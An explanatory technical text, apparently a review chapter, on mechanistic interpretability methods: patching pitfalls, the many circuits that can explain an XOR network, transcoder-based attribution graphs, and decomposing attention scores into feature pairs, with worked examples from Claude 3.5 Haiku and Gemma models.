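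Patching has a subtler problem when researchers change only a chosen direction in the activations. Suppose unit $u$ is 1 when green is left of blue and −1 when it is not, but the rest of the model ignores $u$. The output depends only on unit $v$, which is 0 for both arrangements. The model encodes the relation and does not use it. Now take a picture where the relation is false, so that the activations are $(u, v) = (-1, 0)$, and patch them from a picture where it is true, with activations $(1, 0)$. If we copy only $u$, nothing happens. But if we copy the activations along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$, the result is

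$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

This changes $v$ and therefore the output. The patch activates a pathway that the relation never normally affects, so it only appears to show that the model uses the relation.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over such dormant pathways. Defenders of a method that searches for directions reply that its explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good answer for someone who wants to control a model, but it does not settle whether the model uses a relation. In the example above, the intervention controls the output even though the normal computation ignores the relation. A useful check is whether the patched activations resemble any that occur on real inputs. Here they don't, because $v$ is never 1 for either arrangement.

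### Several mechanisms for one relation

Even if an intervention works exactly as an explanation predicts, a different explanation may predict the same result. For example, a network could compute the relation "the blocks are different colours" in more than one way. Let $a$ mean that the first block is red and $b$ that the second is red, and suppose every block that isn't red is green. The network could compute "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or it could compute "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Both give the XOR of $a$ and $b$, but they use different intermediate steps.

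Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. On average, they could interpret each circuit's units as logic gates in about 536 ways, all consistent with the activations.

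They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for units that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match required that changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching units always gave the same output. The search found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

This test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which counts an algorithm as a simplified description of a network if the two respond alike to corresponding interventions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls causal abstraction necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. An explanation also either passes or fails the test, which makes it hard to apply to explanations that are only partly right.

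XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations might fit by coincidence. Training networks to compute several logical functions at once did reduce the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Enlarging the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These results don't prove that large language models have the same problem, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why.

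Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either, because two very different circuits may differ in size by a single unit. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Researchers who only need to predict or control the output could instead accept several explanations.

To answer a question about a particular relation, it may be enough to rule out the relevant alternative explanations. For example, researchers can check that a model responds to a difference in colour, rather than to the colour of one block, without knowing which of 85 circuits computes "different colours". Such a test can show which comparison the model makes, but not how the model computes it.

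## Tracing how attention matches one internal feature with another

Patching and ablation can test a hypothesis about how a model works, and attribution inside the model can supply that hypothesis. It measures how much earlier features contribute to each internal feature, so the result is a graph of steps instead of a single list of scores.

A transformer alternates attention layers with dense layers, called MLP layers, that process each position in the text separately. A single unit in an MLP layer usually responds to several unrelated things, so attributing an output to that unit explains little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP layers using features that are inactive most of the time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for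 the layer's computation.

If $x^\ell$ is the input to MLP layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

The matrices $W$ hold the learned weights, and the function $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero. The sum lets a feature write to its own layer and every later one, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies. Training penalises prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

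An attribution graph connects the features that are active on one prompt. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the slope of $t$'s input with respect to $s$. This is gradient times input. Ameisen and colleagues make it exact by holding fixed everything between the features that isn't linear, including the attention weights. The edges into a feature then add up to its input. Error nodes supply whatever the transcoder fails to predict, so that the graph's output matches the model's on that prompt.

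### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) computed the attribution graph for this prompt and grouped related features by hand. The "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the "capital" features activated a group that promotes naming a capital city. Both groups then promoted "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connected directly to features that promote "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with something closer to memory.

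Since the graph describes the transcoder's imitation, they tested the path in the original model by setting one group of features at a time to minus twice its normal activation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these probabilities for the next word:

| Features inhibited | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| "Dallas" | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| "capital" | Texas 66% |
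| "state" | Austin 91% |

Without "Dallas", the model still names a state capital, but the wrong one. If "capital" is missing instead, the model identifies Texas but doesn't go on to name its capital. In another test, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

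*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the swap in a much smaller model, Gemma-2 2B. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

General damage to the model does not explain the result of either swap well, but the changes were large. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value. Interventions this large show that the "Texas" step can determine the answer, but they do not show how much the model's normal answer depends on that step rather than on the shortcut.

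The prompt asks for the state containing Dallas, yet inhibiting "state" hardly mattered (last row of the table), so the model may not have used that relation. The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" has a weight but no label, so it doesn't show whether the model looked up which state contains the city or whether "Dallas" activates "Texas" in any context. Comparing the activity of the "Texas" features on this prompt and on one about the mayor of Dallas would help distinguish the two explanations.

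### What the first graphs left out

An attention head computes a score for every position it could read from, then turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The March 2025 graphs treated those weights as given, so they showed what a head moved between positions but not why it read from a particular position.

For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier word "Sally", as an ordinary heatmap could. It does not show the key step, in which the model picks the name that had followed "Aunt". Similarly, when a multiple-choice question asks in what year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945, without showing how the model chose 1945 over 1776 and 1865. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this gap made the graphs "essentially useless". They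 also held attention fixed in their interventions, so those tests could not have filled the gap.

The omission is especially serious for relations. An attention head scores a position by combining information from two places, so the model can use the score to check whether two things match.

### Scoring pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to explain the scores. A head turns the activations at the reading position, $x_q$, into a query, and those at a position it might read from, $x_k$, into a key. Apart from a constant factor, the score is the product of the two:

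$$\text{score} = (W_Q x_q) \cdot (W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_k$$

A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each set of activations as a sum of internal features, $x_q = \sum_i a_i u_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j v_j$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features' activations and $u_i$ and $v_j$ their directions. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \, \big(u_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, v_j\big)$$

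The full version has further terms for constants and for the part of the activations that the autoencoder misses.

Suppose a head at the last word of "the banana is yellow" is scoring the word "banana". On the query side, "yellow" has an activation of 2 and "colour word" has 1. On the key side, "banana" has 3 and "noun" has 1. Let the bracket in the formula be 1 for "yellow" with "banana", 0.5 for "colour word" with "noun", and 0 for the other two pairs:

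| | "banana" (3) | "noun" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" (2) | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | 0 |
| "colour word" (1) | 0 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The score is 6.5. If the sentence contains "red" instead, the activation is still 2, but the bracket for "red" with "banana" is −1. The score becomes −6 + 0.5 = −5.5, although the features of "banana" are the same.

The 6 is also the pair term from the study of interactions. The score is 6.5 with both features, 0.5 without "yellow", 0.5 without "banana" and 0.5 without either, so the pair term is 6.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 6. A list of pairs misses no interactions among larger groups here, because each term of an attention score multiplies one feature from each side.

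Attention weights are harder to break down than scores. A position's weight is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, but it also depends on the scores of the other positions. If the only other position scores 4.5, "banana" gets 88% of the attention. If that position scores 8.5, "banana" gets 12%, although none of its pair terms have changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs for every position, but they have no automatic way to find which other positions mattered.

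They also had to choose which heads to examine, so they calculated how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. The number of sequences of heads that information can pass through grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they put an autoencoder at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. With this design, however, edges through the MLP layers are no longer exact and may describe only inputs very close to the prompt.

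### What the heads matched

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one set of heads marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side. At the second "Aunt", other heads then attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of these heads, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

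A prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why it helps to score pairs of features. At the second "Mary", the "Mary" features matched "token after Mary", and "name of aunt/uncle" features matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", were weak. Separate scores for the query features and the key features would not have shown which query features matched which key features.

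Other prompts produced these matches:

- To complete 'Le contraire de "petit" est' ("The opposite of 'small' is"), heads relied on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. With the "opposite" features inhibited, the model began to predict French synonyms of "small".
- In the question about the war, heads tended to read from positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one. They could not trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the steps before that.

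Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. It says "Yes", or "No" if the question says "red". The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention scores of one set of heads, which they call concordance heads, and lowered those of another set, the discordance heads. "Red" and "banana" did the reverse. Concordance heads turned what they read from "banana" into a feature for plausible properties, and discordance heads turned it into one for discordant statements. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the colour in the question.

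To test this, the researchers kept the prompt about a yellow banana but weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", and there was no clear sign that the model had worked out the sum first.

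This is better evidence of a relation than separate high scores for "banana" and "yellow" would be. But changing "yellow" to "red" changes a concept as well as the relation. A stricter test would compare "the banana is yellow and the cherry is red" with "the banana is red and the cherry is yellow", which contain the same four concepts.

### Rhymes and foreign cities

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for examining one attention head across many texts. One of the heads they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku matches rhymes. In a poem where an earlier line ends in "dream", the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The top feature pair matches a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The rhyme determines where the head attends, but the head copies only the line break, which makes the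 model more likely to start a new line.

Another head responds to places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and wrongly say they are all in one country, when one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. Before the head's matrices act on them, the directions for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar (a mean cosine similarity of 0.17). The head's query for the country and its keys for those cities point in largely opposite directions (−0.47), while the query's similarity to the keys for cities elsewhere is close to zero (0.01).

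In ordinary text, this head is much harder to understand. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An attention heatmap would have highlighted "a", which has nothing to do with either country. The pair scores showed an "Ivory Coast" feature matching a "Zambian" feature at "a", which an earlier head had put there using information from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with each of 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27, so the mismatch between countries matters but doesn't explain the whole effect.

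### When a pair is a relation

A feature pair provides much of what a heatmap lacks. It shows both features and the different role each plays, and it disappears if either is missing. It can also be negative when the two features don't fit together. However, a pair alone is not enough to identify a relation.

The query and key roles may not match the roles in the relation. In the example, "yellow" is on the query side because it comes after "banana", and later tokens in a language model attend to earlier ones.

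The meaning of a match also depends on which features the head writes in response. "Yellow" with "banana" is a positive pair for one head and a negative pair for another, and only the features they write show that one head signals agreement and the other disagreement. Someone who saw only the rhyming pair might conclude that the head helps choose rhyming words.

People also choose the labels, and they make mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Looking only at sample texts, they had thought it represented any sum ending in 5. They discovered the error because they could check every two-digit addition. Nobody could check a feature for bananas this completely, because there are too many possible texts about them.

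Labels for heads can also be too narrow. When Luger and colleagues examined the head that selects multiple-choice answers, none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find any content the model has marked as relevant, including the next speaker in a dialogue. Another head links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The pairs suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999, but a test of each year showed strong attention only up to 1986.

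Finally, a pair from one prompt is only one example. Suppose a head in an image model compares a green block in column 2 with a blue block in column 6, and the pair "column 2" and "column 6" has a high score. The head might compute "left of", or it might respond only to those two columns. If it computes "left of", columns 3 and 7 should also score high, and columns 6 and 2 should not. We can use the same shift and swap to distinguish the relation from a shortcut by editing the picture. But if the model has separate features for columns, we can calculate the bracket in the formula for every pair of columns without making new pictures.

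### Graphs for pictures

Nobody has yet published such a table for "left of", but Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended attribution graphs to a model that processes images. They trained a separate transcoder for each MLP layer of Gemma-3-4B, using text, captioned photographs and questions about images. The model converts each image into 256 tokens, which it processes along with the text.

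Yang and colleagues showed the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those from a picture of Earth, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. They also traced why the model miscounts a hand with six fingers. Features for a hand strongly activated "five", which outweighed the visual features for the number six. Features that combined what something looks like with what it means appeared only from about layer 20 of 34.

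The planet experiment tests concepts, since it replaces one object with another and includes no relation that could be changed. Yang and colleagues also held attention fixed, so their graphs have the same gap as the first graphs for text. If Gemma uses attention to compare the positions of a handle and a spout, the graph can show that information about both reached the answer, but it can't show the comparison.

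Another reason Yang and colleagues' interventions are weaker evidence than those on Claude is that they ran them on the model with its MLP layers replaced by transcoders, so the results show how the imitation behaves. Features for image tokens are also harder to label than features for words. To label them, Yang and colleagues used maps of where the vision component attends, which they report sometimes miss the relevant region. They have tested only one model, and its graphs contained many near-duplicate visual features.

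### How closely the graphs match the model

A transcoder is a surrogate model, so its features are only as informative as its imitation is accurate. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for a smaller test model with 18 layers. Despite the lower error, when Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the test model's MLP layers, it predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. They had left out the easiest prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident.

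Error nodes correct the output but explain nothing, because a graph can't trace their inputs. Two scores measure how much of a graph they take up. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the graph can trace through features all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than errors. It is unrelated to completeness in Integrated Gradients. One representative graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, as Yang and colleagues used, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78.

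Pruning removes more. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence and count the rest as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the papers are simpler still, because people group the remaining nodes and leave out those that seem uninteresting. A graph also shows only active features, so if a model answers because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, the default graph doesn't include them.

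A graph could account for the output and still describe the wrong steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which is good, but some edges could still be wrong. They also made the same changes to the original model and to the version the graph describes, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of steps are less trustworthy than single edges.

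The tests of individual paths somewhat favor the predicted result, because the researchers usually tried changes at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues add that their method of changing features guarantees some of the predicted effects in earlier layers, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Attention is also hard to trace because many heads often do the same job. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of the heads. They needed to alter fewer than half as many when they prevented the other heads from adjusting, which is another sign of self-repair. A relation might also be spread over several heads, none of which can be understood alone. Luger and colleagues suspect this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

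All of this work explains one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), explaining a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

Better transcoders may reduce the errors. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 with openly available software, although for much smaller models than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both that software and the library it uses to compute its graphs, by Hanna and colleagues, hold attention fixed, so neither can show which features a head matched.
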